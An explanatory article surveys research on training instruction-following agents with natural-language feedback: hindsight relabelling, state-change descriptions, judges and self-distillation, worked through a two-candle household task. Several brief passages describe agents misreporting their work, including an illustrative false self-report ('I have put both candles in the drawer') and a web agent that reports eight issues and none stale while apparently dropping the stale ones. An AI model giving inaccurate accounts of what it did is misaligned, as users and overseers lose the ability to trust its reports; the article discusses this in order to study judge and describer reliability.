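# Using natural-language explanations as feedback to train instruction-following agents

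## What is an explanation, and how can it train an agent?

An instruction-following agent is a program that receives a task in words and tries to carry it out in a simulated house, on a website, on a computer desktop or with a robot's body. Developers commonly train such an agent by letting it attempt tasks many times and returning one number per attempt, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. A sentence can give more information, such as what the agent did, what changed in the room, or which action was wrong and what would have been right. Several lines of research try to turn such sentences into a training signal.

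The methods differ in which text they use, who or what writes it, and how it changes the agent. They are all motivated by a weakness of using a single number as feedback, which a small household task can illustrate.

### Two candles and a drawer

Suppose a household agent gets the instruction "put two candles in the drawer". *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator with 120 rooms and six types of task, one of which follows the template "put two {obj} in {recep}", where {obj} is an object and {recep} is a container. The agent issues short commands (go to, take, put, open) and reads short replies, such as "You open the drawer 1. The drawer 1 is empty." If a command fails or changes nothing, the simulator prints "Nothing happens". In the paper's training runs, each attempt lasts at most 50 steps.

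The agent is the system that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from all past actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. In current work the policy is usually a language model. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its observations and actions in order.

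In an illustrative trajectory of thirty steps, the agent takes a candle from the countertop and puts it in the drawer by step 9. It takes a second candle out of a cabinet at step 18 and puts it on a shelf at step 19. It then opens and closes cabinets until the attempt ends at step 30, with one candle in the drawer and one on the shelf.

One of the two standard ways to train the agent to do better is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce chosen actions. Shridhar and colleagues trained their agent this way, using a rule-based expert that split each task into sub-goals, such as finding the object and placing it, and supplied the right action at every step. In the text version of the simulator, their best agents completed 54% of the two-object tasks in familiar rooms and 65% in new ones, though those test sets had only 24 and 17 tasks. The drawback is that this method needs an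 expert. Leike and colleagues add that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the source it copies.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent tries things, receives a numerical reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that raise the expected total. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, write that total as

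$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1}$$

where $r_{k+1}$ is the reward after action number $k+1$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the candle task every term is zero except possibly the last one, because the reward arrives only at the end and only for success. Such a reward is sparse.

### Why one number teaches slowly

The example attempt earns a reward of 0, which doesn't distinguish step 18, where the agent correctly took the second candle, from step 19, where it wrongly put the candle on the shelf. Working out which actions produced an outcome is called the credit-assignment problem, and it is harder in long tasks. Zhang (2026) writes in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that an agent's attempts usually last from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that one wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

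What would it take to establish that step 19 was at fault? One could restore the house to its state just before that step, swap in a different action, let the agent finish, and repeat both versions often enough to compare averages. Zhang defines credit as this difference:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{actual action}) - R(\text{alternative action}) \mid \text{same state before the step}\right]$$

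Suppose the agent would succeed 10% of the time after using the shelf and 80% of the time after using the drawer. The credit of step 19 is then 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Measuring credit for thirty steps takes many extra attempts, and outside a simulator it is often impossible to return the house to an earlier state.

The final reward is a poor substitute for an explanation because it carries so little information. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a single bit of information per rollout", where a rollout is one attempt. Identifying one step among thirty takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. A success-or-failure reward supplies at most one bit, and it averages less than half a bit for an agent that succeeds one time in ten.

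Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the baseline for most newer methods. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

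GRPO is popular partly because it saves memory. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, it doesn't need the extra network that older methods train to estimate how promising a situation is. But its feedback is no more detailed than the reward. If two of eight candle attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every step of the failed trajectory above gets −0.58, including the nine steps that put the first candle where it belonged. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and learning stalls, as Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails all eight in about two groups out of three.

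*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on ALFWorld that comes close to measuring how much this lowers success rates in practice. The method finds identical states that several attempts pass through, scores the agent's next actions against each other, and adds this step-level score to the GRPO advantage. The paper tests the method with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The table shows the version with the division, so the step-level score is the only difference from GRPO; the other training settings, including the number of attempts per group, were the same. The success rates are averages over three runs, and on the two-object tasks the spread between runs was 5 to 7 points.

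| Task | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | With step-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object | 1.5 billion | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Place two objects | 1.5 billion | 53.5% | 76.4% |
| Place one object | 7 billion | 90.8% | 97.7% |
| Place two objects | 7 billion | 64.7% | 79.2% |

On two-object tasks, like the candle task, better credit assignment added about 23 points with the smaller model and 14.5 with the larger one. On one-object tasks, it added about 9 and 7. So the missing information about steps hurts performance, especially on the longer tasks.

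This is also a reason not to overstate the value of verbal feedback, because the step-level method uses none. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit in the training of language models, and explanations have to prove useful compared with these. But matching states also has limits. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes a case from ALFWorld in which a coarse matching rule treats two empty-handed visits to the same countertop as identical, although the agent had already taken and moved a target object before one of them. The same problem arises when an agent has stored one candle and still has to store another. Matching also needs some attempts to turn out better than others. When all eight fail, the step-level scores are also zero, whereas a person who watched one of those failures could still point to step 19.

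### What counts as an explanation

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, define an explanation, in the sense that fits this use, as a text that links a situation, the agent's behaviour in it, and the abstract structure of the task. In their example, an agent has just switched on an oven. "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation because it connects the action to the purpose of the task. "The oven is silver" is true but is not an explanation unless the colour matters to the task.

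In the candle example, "you put the second candle on the shelf, but the instruction asks for both in the drawer" is an explanation, while "the drawer has a brass handle" is not. These explanations are meant to help the system learn the task, whereas most work on "explainable AI" uses text to help people understand a system.

Lampinen and colleagues admit that the definition of an explanation has no sharp boundary. No description can list every property of a room, so people tend to mention the ones that matter, and a plain description then partly serves as an explanation. For example, "One candle is in the drawer and one is on the shelf" contains no judgement, but comparing it with the instruction makes the failure obvious.

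It therefore helps to sort the texts by content and by writer:

| Kind of text | Usual writer | Example for the illustrative attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Description of what the agent did | A person watching, a captioning model, or the simulator | "The agent put one candle in the drawer and another on the shelf." |
| State-change description | A program or model that compares before and after | "The drawer was empty and now holds one candle. The cabinet has lost a candle and the shelf has gained one." |
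| Verdict with reasons | A judge: a person, or a model that reads the trajectory | "Failure. The instruction asks for two candles in the drawer, and there is only one." |
| Correction | A person or a model that knows the task | "At step 19, put the second candle in the drawer, not on the shelf." |
| The agent's own account | The agent | "I have put both candles in the drawer." |

A correction and a verdict with reasons are both critiques, and both meet Lampinen and colleagues' definition of an explanation. The two kinds of description meet it only when they refer to the task. The table includes the agent's own account because collecting it takes no extra effort. The example of such an account is deliberately false, to show that an agent's report may not match the actual state of the drawer.

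An agent can also learn different things from two texts about the same mistake. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) summarises work by Sumers and colleagues in which instructions provide information about the policy and descriptions provide it about the reward. For example, the instruction "Put that candle in the drawer" specifies one action, while the description "Candles on the shelf don't count" specifies no particular action but still applies when the agent is in another room with other candles.

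### Five routes from text to training

A text changes nothing in a neural network until some procedure converts it into an adjustment of the network's weights.

One method, hindsight relabelling, replaces the instruction of a failed attempt with one that describes what the agent achieved, so the thirty steps above become a successful example of "put one candle in the drawer".

Another method uses the text to compute a reward. A judge compares "one candle in the drawer, one on the shelf" with the instruction and returns a reward of 0. This is valuable when no simulator provides a reward, but the agent again gets only one bit per attempt, which doesn't help it find step 19.

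Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards before the final one. For example, the agent might receive a reward of, say, 0.5 when a description shows the first candle in the drawer, before it finishes the task.

The agent can also learn to predict the text, or to imitate the behaviour the text leads to. Song and colleagues do both. In the candle case, the agent would either learn to predict the sentence "the second candle belongs in the drawer", or read it, try again, and learn to make its first attempts more like the corrected second one.

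The remaining approach uses the agent's own model as a self-teacher by adding the critique to its input. Given "the second candle belongs in the drawer", the self-teacher re-evaluates the original thirty steps. It assigns a lower probability to "put candle 2 on shelf 1" at step 19, while the probabilities of most other steps should barely change. The agent then trains to match the self-teacher's probabilities without seeing the critique. Hübotter and colleagues call this self-distillation.

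These routes preserve very different amounts of the information in the text. A judge's check reduces a paragraph to a 0 or a 1, while a self-teacher can produce a separate signal for every word the agent wrote. A more detailed signal is not necessarily safer, though. Zhang treats the output of judges and similar models as a proxy for credit until someone has compared it with the results of changing the action. A critique that confidently but wrongly blames step 12 would push the agent away from a good step.

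Although a language model can read a critique and try again without any change to its weights, changing them is useful because the critique is usually missing once the agent is in use. Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over a conversation with feedback improved the model's second attempts but did little for its first ones. They tested puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing, while Hübotter and colleagues tested science questions, tool use and programming. None of these tasks involves thirty moves around a house, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to the candle task.

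### Where the idea came from

People gave agents advice in words before the current methods existed. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback*, Ling and Fidler (2017) mentioned earlier systems that translated a person's advice into a short program for a maze or simulated robot soccer, but they doubted that this approach would scale to tasks with many possible actions. They motivated their own work with the example of a household robot that keeps serving food on an ashtray, whose owner wants to correct it without editing its software.

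They argued that a sentence is a stronger learning signal than a numerical reward because it can point to the mistake and suggest the fix. They tested this on image captions. In one example, a model wrote "a cat sitting on a sidewalk", and a person replied that there was a dog on the sidewalk, not a cat. A second network used the reply to mark each phrase of new captions as correct, wrong or irrelevant, and these marks gave the captioning model a reward for each phrase. In 2,999 cases where something needed replacing, 89% of the replies contained the wrong word and 89% contained the right one. The interface asked people to describe one mistake at a time and how to correct it, so these figures somewhat overstate how often spontaneous feedback would contain those words. The model learned more from the feedback than from additional captions that people had written independently.

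In 2018, Leike and colleagues described a different approach, reward modelling. A user judges outcomes, a separate model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. The user doesn't have to know which step went wrong, because the agent's learning algorithm has to work that out. The approach depends on the paper's explicit assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper describes language as one promising form of feedback, if a system could translate ordinary remarks into the rigid format the reward model needs.

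A year later, Luketina and colleagues surveyed the uses of language in reinforcement learning and drew a still useful distinction between language-conditional and language-assisted learning. In language-conditional learning, the words are part of the task, as in the candle instruction. In language-assisted learning, which includes feedback by explanation, the agent could in principle manage without the words but learns faster with them. The survey covers instructions, game manuals and rewards derived from text, but Lampinen and colleagues noted in 2022 that it does not mention explanations.

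Much of the early work used artificial sentences built from simple templates. Lampinen and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge of language, so they had to see similar explanations many times to learn anything from them. An agent that teaches itself must already be able to read a criticism and spot its own mistake, so this approach became possible only with large language models.

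## Can a failed attempt be reused by describing what the agent did?

The illustrative candle attempt would have succeeded if the instruction had been to put a candle on the shelf. Hindsight relabelling makes use of this. A describer, which can be a person, a program or a neural network, looks at the attempt and writes "put a candle on the shelf". The training program then stores a copy of the attempt with the new instruction and a reward of 1 instead of 0, and the agent trains on that copy.

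Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the technique in 2017 as "hindsight experience replay", for agents whose goals were states of the world, such as a target position. Relabelling was easy there, because a program could copy the position the agent had reached into the goal. To state the requirement more generally, let $f_g(s)$ be 1 if the state $s$ satisfies the instruction $g$, and 0 otherwise. A describer $m$ has to turn the final state $s_T$ into an instruction that this state satisfies:

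$$f_{m(s_T)}(s_T) = 1$$

For the candle attempt, "put a candle on the shelf" meets the condition and "put two candles in the drawer" doesn't.

The relabelled copy is valid training data because the instruction doesn't affect how the house responds to commands. The command "put candle 2 on shelf 1" puts the candle on the shelf whatever the agent was trying to do. But the example is still inefficient. In the last eleven steps the agent only opens and closes cabinets, and an agent trained to imitate the whole record would learn to do that too. Cutting the record after step 19 solves this part of the problem.

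Relabelling cannot show the agent how to do the original task. No copy of this attempt contains two candles in a drawer, so the agent has to learn that combination from other examples, with "drawer" in one and "two" in another. The relabelled copy also doesn't indicate that step 19 was a mistake, since step 19 is the decisive correct action under the new instruction. Still, the method gives the agent something to learn from when all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail, because a describer may be able to relabel all eight as successes at other tasks.

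### Many instructions fit one outcome

When a goal is a position, a program can reuse a failed attempt by making the position the agent reached the new goal, but an instruction in words has to be written. Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, point out two difficulties. The first is that one outcome fits several instructions, so an agent that has lifted a banana has obeyed both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". The second is that there is no ready-made rule for turning an outcome into an instruction.

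The candle attempt can be accurately described as "put a candle on the shelf", "put one candle in the drawer and one on the shelf", "move two candles" or "open the drawer". Each description would teach the agent something different, and the best choice depends on what people will later ask it to do. To choose a description, researchers have either trained a model from scratch to describe attempts or used an existing model that could already do so.

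*HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) uses the agent's own successes to train a second network that writes instructions. Whenever the agent succeeds, the simulator's reward confirms that the instruction fits the final state. The second network learns from these pairs to write an instruction for a given final state. When the agent fails, the network writes the substitute instruction.

The experiments used a 10 by 10 grid with ten objects and instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". An attempt ended when the agent picked up an object or after 40 steps. The describer was first used after 1,000 successes, when it was right about 18% of the time, and its accuracy reached 78% after 5 million steps. Without relabelling, the agent's success rate was still only about 10% at that point, close to random. With relabelling, it did nearly as well as an agent that received perfect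 descriptions from the simulator. The two networks improved together, because better descriptions helped train the agent and a better agent produced more correct pairs for training the describer.

This only works if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. Picking an object at random in a room with ten of them succeeds fairly often, but random commands in a house will almost never put two candles in a drawer. Cideron and colleagues also note that their describer cannot produce instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key", because a final state shows what the agent picked up but not what else the instruction would have allowed.

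Röder, Eppe and Wermter (2022), in *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of two objects. In their hardest setting, with 81 possible instructions, the arm reached the right object about 65% of the time when a learned model described what it had done, 40% without relabelling, and only 30% when a program supplied descriptions that were always correct. One explanation they offer is that relabelling treats every failure as a misunderstood instruction. If the arm aims for the green cube as instructed but moves badly and touches the blue one, the relabelled copy pairs the words "blue cube" with a movement aimed at the green one. They also suggest that the learned model's more varied and sometimes wrong instructions made the policy more robust. They tested neither explanation, and differences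 in the three easier settings were smaller and mixed.

### Borrowing a describer

Sumers and colleagues avoided the need for lucky successes by using Flamingo, an 80-billion-parameter model that had learned to describe images from internet data. Their agent lived in a simulated 3D home and had learned to lift things by imitating people. They had removed every training episode that mentioned the test objects, so the agent could lift a plane but had not learned the word "plane". The agent made about 10,000 attempts at "Lift an object". Flamingo answered the question "What is this object?" for the last image of each attempt, and a program put "Lift a" in front of the answer. The agent then trained by imitation on the attempts, paired with these new instructions.

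With ten objects in the room, the agent's success rate at lifting the named object rose from 7.1% to 64.4%. It reached 97.9% with labels taken from the simulator's records, so the attempts contained nearly all the information the agent needed, and the describer's errors caused the gap between 64.4% and 97.9%.

A second experiment addressed the problem that one outcome can match many instructions. Sumers and colleagues used five objects in varying colours and relabelled the same set of attempts twice, asking Flamingo first for the object's name and then for its colour. The agent trained on names followed naming instructions 83.0% of the time, and the agent trained on colours followed colour instructions 80.6% of the time, both up from a little under 20%. The wording of the question determined which of several true descriptions the agent learned from, but someone still had to know in advance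 that names or colours would matter.

The experiment covered only one action, which the agent had already mastered, and used one image per attempt. One image is not enough for the candle task, where the last image might show a closed drawer and no candles.

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, had the describer read the whole trajectory, and repeated the process. Their agent operated web pages and software tools, and every component was the same language model with different prompts. The agent first explores without an instruction. The describer writes an instruction for what it did, the agent tries to follow that instruction, and the describer writes a new one for the second trajectory. This goes on for up to five rounds or until another prompt to the model judges that instruction and trajectory match. If $p_k(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ after $k$ rounds,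 then

$$p_k(\tau) = \sum_{\tau', g'} p_{k-1}(\tau')\; p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau')\; p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g')$$

where $\tau'$ is the previous trajectory and $g'$ the instruction the describer wrote for it. Aimless wandering tends to drop out, because the describer turns it into an instruction with a purpose and the agent then acts on that.

MiniWoB++ is a collection of small web pages for jobs such as booking flights and answering email. On its ten hardest tasks, the agent's average score was 46.8 without examples, 53.0 with examples labelled once and 61.0 with examples relabelled repeatedly. Murty and colleagues put the examples in the agent's prompt and left training on them to future work. Each round requires the agent to act again, so the method needs more agent runs than recycling old failures.

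In their other test, ToolQA, an agent answers questions using databases, calculators and similar tools. The best version gained a little over 2 points there. In a control, Murty and colleagues shuffled the instructions among the examples, so that each trajectory had the wrong one. The shuffled examples still helped, and correct matching added only 0.8 points. Much of the benefit on ToolQA apparently came from seeing valid sequences of actions, whatever instructions they were paired with.

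### What an agent can learn from descriptions alone

Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, studied an agent that gets no feedback except descriptions. In round $t$ the agent receives a situation $s_t$ and an instruction $x_t$, and produces a response $y_t$, which may be an entire trajectory. A teacher then supplies one instruction that describes the response. The teacher never demonstrates the right behaviour and never gives a reward. The agent's hidden score is $P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the instruction the agent had received. Regret is the total shortfall over $T$ rounds compared with the best possible responses:

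$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t) \right)$$

Misra and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, learning can take far too long. If there are $K$ possible responses, every algorithm has some world in which its regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$. The average shortfall per round then shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{K/T}$, so the agent needs more than $K$ rounds to make it small. An agent that chooses among ten commands at each of thirty steps has $K = 10^{30}$ possible responses.

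The agent can still learn efficiently if the teacher's probabilities have a simple structure, $P(x \mid y, s) = f(x)^\top g(y, s)$. Here $g$ summarises the response and its situation in $d$ numbers, and $f$ does the same for the instruction. The agent knows $g$ from the start and has to learn $f$, which belongs to a known family of candidates. In the candle example, the agent is given features of each trajectory, such as where the candles ended up, and only has to learn how words relate to those features. Regret then grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Regret also depends on $d$ and the size of the family, but not on the number of possible responses.

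The algorithm behind this guarantee picks the response with the highest estimated score plus a bonus for being unlike responses the teacher has already described. So the guarantee covers an agent that deliberately tries unfamiliar responses as well as relabelling its attempts. In an image-selection test where the structural assumption did not hold, the algorithm still had 4.8% less regret than the next best method.

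The theory scores success using the teacher's own distribution, so its guarantee covers only agreement with the teacher. If a describer always calls the shelf a drawer, an agent told to put both candles in the drawer can put them on the shelf and have zero regret.

### AgentHER and its second opinion

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies relabelling to agents that use websites and software tools, and checks the labels more carefully than the earlier systems did. The pipeline has four stages:

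1. A failure detector classifies the failure and estimates how serious it is. It discards attempts with major errors, such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning, and attempts that produced nothing usable.
2. An outcome extractor lists what the agent achieved, using only facts that appear in the observations.
3. One language model, GPT-4o mini, turns the list into a new instruction and gives a confidence score. A second model from a different developer, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the trajectory and rejects the instruction if any part of it lacks support. The first model gets up to three tries.
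4. A program converts the accepted pairs into training data, some for imitation and some for preference training. In the preference data, the agent learns to favour the combination of new instruction and trajectory over the combination of original instruction and the same trajectory.

The last stage also teaches the agent that this trajectory doesn't satisfy the original instruction. Removing the preference training lowered performance by 2.5 points.

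For the main test, Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes on 612 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses shopping sites, forums and other websites. The trained agents were evaluated on 200 other tasks. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the failures and cost $2.98 to run. Compared with training on successes alone, relabelling added 7.6 to 8.7 points for four models. On ToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, it added 7.6 to 11.4 points. All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current agents, which may not gain the same amount.

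Tests with the smallest Qwen model of the four, which has 7 billion parameters, show where the improvement comes from:

| Training data | Success rate on new WebArena tasks | Invalid labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% | |
| Successes only | 17.8% | |
| Failures with random instructions | 20.4% | |
| Relabelled failures, no confidence threshold | 22.3% | 15.0% |
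| Relabelled failures, one model | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| Relabelled failures, two different models | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Ding presents the result for random instructions as a loss of 6.1 points compared with the full method, but it is also 2.6 points better than training on successes alone. As with the shuffled examples on ToolQA, part of the full method's 8.7-point gain doesn't depend on a matching description, though about 6 points of it do seem to depend on one.

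*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) also compares results with and without relabelling. Its system writes lessons from past attempts into a text library that the agent consults later, without changing the agent's weights. When an attempt fails, a language model writes a task that the agent's behaviour would have solved. The agent then attempts the new task from scratch and a grader marks the result, so the system doesn't rely on the new description being correct. About half of the failures become successes this way.

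With Kirtania and colleagues' best method for building the library, relabelling raised success on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, from 56.8% to 61.7% with one planning model and from 65.8% to 68.3% with another. It added 3.4 points on a customer-service benchmark and 1.7 on spreadsheets. They argue that a relabelled success yields advice about what to do, whereas a failure yields only warnings. That is plausible, but the version with relabelling also had more attempts to learn from and used about 40% more language-model calls while building the library. A fairer comparison would give the version without relabelling the same number of extra attempts at ordinary tasks.

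### Descriptions that are too general

A describer can meet the formal condition by writing something that is true of almost any attempt. "Move something" accurately describes the candle attempt, so it passes accuracy checks, but it teaches the agent almost nothing.

Ding prompts the describer to match the complexity of the original instruction, but both worked examples in the paper drop the difficult part. In one, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has vegan menus and is open after 9 pm on Sundays. The new instruction is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. It omits the star and the late opening, conditions that the trajectory satisfies "vacuously" according to the paper's rationale.

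In the other, worse example, a user asks for a software project's open issues that nobody has updated in the past 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues, selects the 8 with recent updates, and reports that there are 8 open issues and none are stale. The new instruction is to list all open issues with labels and dates, and both models accept it, with confidence scores of 0.86 and 0.91, even though the agent's answer covers only 8 of the 11. The other three appear to be the stale issues the user wanted. The agent probably kept the recently updated issues instead of the stale ones, but the pipeline attributed the failure to a search with no matches.

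### Descriptions of things that did not happen

Cideron and colleagues tested how much false labels matter by deliberately corrupting a perfect describer. Each attribute had a 50% chance of being swapped, so "blue" might become "green", yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. This result is encouraging, but the errors were random, and random errors partly cancel out over many examples.

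A real describer's errors can follow a pattern that harms the agent even when fewer labels are wrong. Sumers and colleagues tried to improve Flamingo's labels by first showing it 32 labelled examples. The share of correct labels rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without the examples, Flamingo's wrong answers were often irrelevant, such as "ping pong paddle" for a racket, and did little damage because no test instruction used those words. With the examples, Flamingo nearly always named one of the ten test objects, and when the view was difficult it often named one in the background. The agent therefore learned to lift the wrong object in response to words that the test instructions used.

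Sumers and colleagues distinguish accuracy, the share of all attempts with a correct label, from precision, the share of correct labels among those that name a test object. In their regression across the ten objects and four sets of labels, precision had nearly ten times the effect of accuracy on the agent's success, so doubtful labels are better discarded. When they dropped the half in which Flamingo was least confident, the agent trained with the 32-example prompt improved from 52.9% to 78.6%. Murty and colleagues also gained 7 points on MiniWoB++ by checking their examples by hand and removing the wrong ones.

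Ding's second model automates this kind of filtering. Three doctoral students judged whether sampled trajectories were complete demonstrations of their new instructions. On WebArena, they found 97.1% of 137 accepted labels valid (four invalid), compared with 94.1% of 169 (ten invalid) when only one model was used. These counts are too small to establish that the second model halves the error rate, although agents trained on the labels it accepted did perform slightly better. The filter also appears to reject many valid labels, as the students considered 12 of 31 rejected labels valid. If no instruction passes both models, the published algorithm can still keep one that the first model rated just below the threshold and the second never checked.

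### Drift towards easy instructions

Relabelling adds examples of what the agent already does, and agents do easy things more often than difficult ones. BAGEL's repeated rounds may strengthen this bias toward easy tasks, since a trajectory is kept only if the model can describe it and the agent can carry out the description. Murty and colleagues found that every example for the flight-booking page was for a flight in December, while the test dates were spread more evenly across the year. For questions about scientific papers, the model wrote general questions with descriptive answers, but the test questions required specific numbers, and the agent answered none of them correctly.

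Ding addresses the concern by sorting instructions into 18 clusters by meaning. The relabelled instructions cover 14 clusters and the original successes cover 11. But there were 2,144 relabelled instructions and only 500 successes, and a larger collection tends to cover more clusters anyway. The clusters also group instructions by topic, not difficulty, so an instruction to find any Italian restaurant may fall in the same cluster as one with four further conditions.

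Repeating the whole process helps less each time. In Ding's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the first round of relabelling added 8.7 points, the second 1.4 and the third 0.3. The share of failures that the pipeline could relabel also fell, from 71.5% to 66.0%. Ding suggests this is because the better agent's failures are harder to relabel. Drift could also contribute. One could test for it by counting the conditions in each instruction before and after relabelling, and by scoring the trained agents separately on tasks with many conditions.

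## Can a description of what changed show whether the instruction was followed?

Hindsight relabelling means trying to find an instruction that fits what the agent did, whereas a judge decides whether the result fits the original instruction. A state-change description could make the judge's decision easier, because it reduces thirty steps to the few things that changed.

### The check on the candle attempt

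The check begins with a record of the house before the agent acts. In the example attempt, candle 1 is on the countertop, candle 2 is in a cabinet and the drawer is empty. After step 30, candle 1 is in the drawer and candle 2 is on the shelf. The resulting description is that the countertop and cabinet have each lost a candle, and the drawer and shelf have each gained one.

The judge then lists what the instruction requires and looks for evidence on each point.

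| Requirement | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts one candle in the drawer | Candle 1 moved from the countertop to the drawer by step 9 and stayed there | Yes |
| The agent puts another candle in the drawer | Candle 2 moved from the cabinet to the shelf | No |

The instruction requires both, so the judge marks the attempt as a failure. To find the first wrong step, the judge goes through the changes one action at a time. Step 18 put candle 2 in the agent's hand, which the task requires. Step 19 put it on the shelf, which the task doesn't require. Step 19 was the first wrong step, though the agent still had eleven more steps in which to move the candle.

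The "before" record matters because the final state alone doesn't show what the agent changed. If the drawer already held a candle and the agent added one more, a judge that saw only the final state would count two candles and report success.

Developers of desktop agents already use prompts like this. The judge in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares the first and last screenshots, identifies what changed, and checks each key point of the task against the evidence, including exact values. *SCOUT* (2026) has its judge write a checklist before it sees the attempt. Each item states what the instruction requires, where the result would appear (on screen or at a path on disk), and which probe would verify it. Writing the checklist first is sensible because a judge that has just watched an agent store one candle might write a checklist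 that requires only one, even if the instruction requires more.

The description can be wrong. In *Heed*, Yardımcı (2026) asked a small vision-language model for notes on 120 images from a household robot's recorded attempts. Half were the first image of an attempt. With two of the prompt wordings, the model wrote that the task was complete for 118 and 110 of the images. These must have included at least 58 and 50 of the 60 first images, which were taken before the robot had started. One safeguard is to give the instruction only to the model that judges whether it was followed, not to the model that describes the change.

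The first wrong step can also be hard to find even when every description is accurate. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the earliest step at which each mistake became identifiable in 300 failed desktop attempts. Many mistakes became identifiable only several steps after the agent made them. If the candle agent had taken a bar of soap from the cabinet at step 18, "The cabinet has lost an object" would look like progress, and a judge might blame the later step where the soap became noticeable. The paper's models for judging single steps agree with people about 90% of the time, but human annotators located the root causes in its benchmark.

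### A judge that practises describing changes

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a judge of this kind into a training system for agents that operate desktop software. Its "World State Model" is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The model reads all the screenshots of an attempt, writes a short caption for each, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Separately, it describes the visual differences between the screenshots taken just before and just after a single action.

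The World State Model was trained jointly on two sets of data from GPT-4o. For the first, two agents attempted 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, GPT-4o judged the attempts, and Sun and colleagues kept the 860 judgements that agreed with the benchmark's test of success. For the second, GPT-4o described the differences between 1,000 pairs of screenshots.

To see what the descriptions added, Sun and colleagues trained another version on the judgements alone. They report each judge's precision, which is the share of the attempts it labelled successful that had actually succeeded. All the judges in this table read every screenshot, and the tasks come from OSWorld.

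| Judge | All tasks | Professional and office software |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| Trained on judgements | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Trained on judgements and change descriptions | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 70.4% |

The descriptions added 2.8 and 4.3 points, and 2.5 on AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents' attempts. The share of "failure" verdicts that were right rose by 1 to 3 points. These gains are useful and consistent, but most of the improvement came from training on judgements. The second column is the better test because the full set of tasks includes the Chrome tasks that the judge trained on.

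This experiment also tests something narrower than the candle check. The World State Model judges an attempt from the screenshots and its own captions, without being given a list of changes. So the result is that training the model to describe changes makes it slightly better at judging attempts. The comparison doesn't rule out that some of the improvement came from having 1,000 more training examples of any kind.

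### From verdict to reward

The World State Model's verdict includes whether the task succeeded, which steps were redundant, the number of the first wrong step, what was wrong with it and what the agent should have done instead. A program converts this into labels for single actions:

- If the attempt succeeded without redundant steps, every action gets a positive label.
- If it succeeded but became redundant at some step, only the actions before that step get one.
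- If it failed, the actions before the first error get positive labels and the error gets a negative one. Later actions get no label.

In the candle attempt, steps 1 to 18 would get positive labels, step 19 a negative one, and steps 20 to 30 none. That is much fairer than plain GRPO, which penalises all thirty steps equally.

For each positive label, the agent faces the same situation again and proposes eight actions. The reward for a proposed action $a$, given the approved action $a_T$, is

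$$r(a, a_T) = \mathbb{1}[\text{same type of action}] + r_{\text{dist}}(a, a_T)$$

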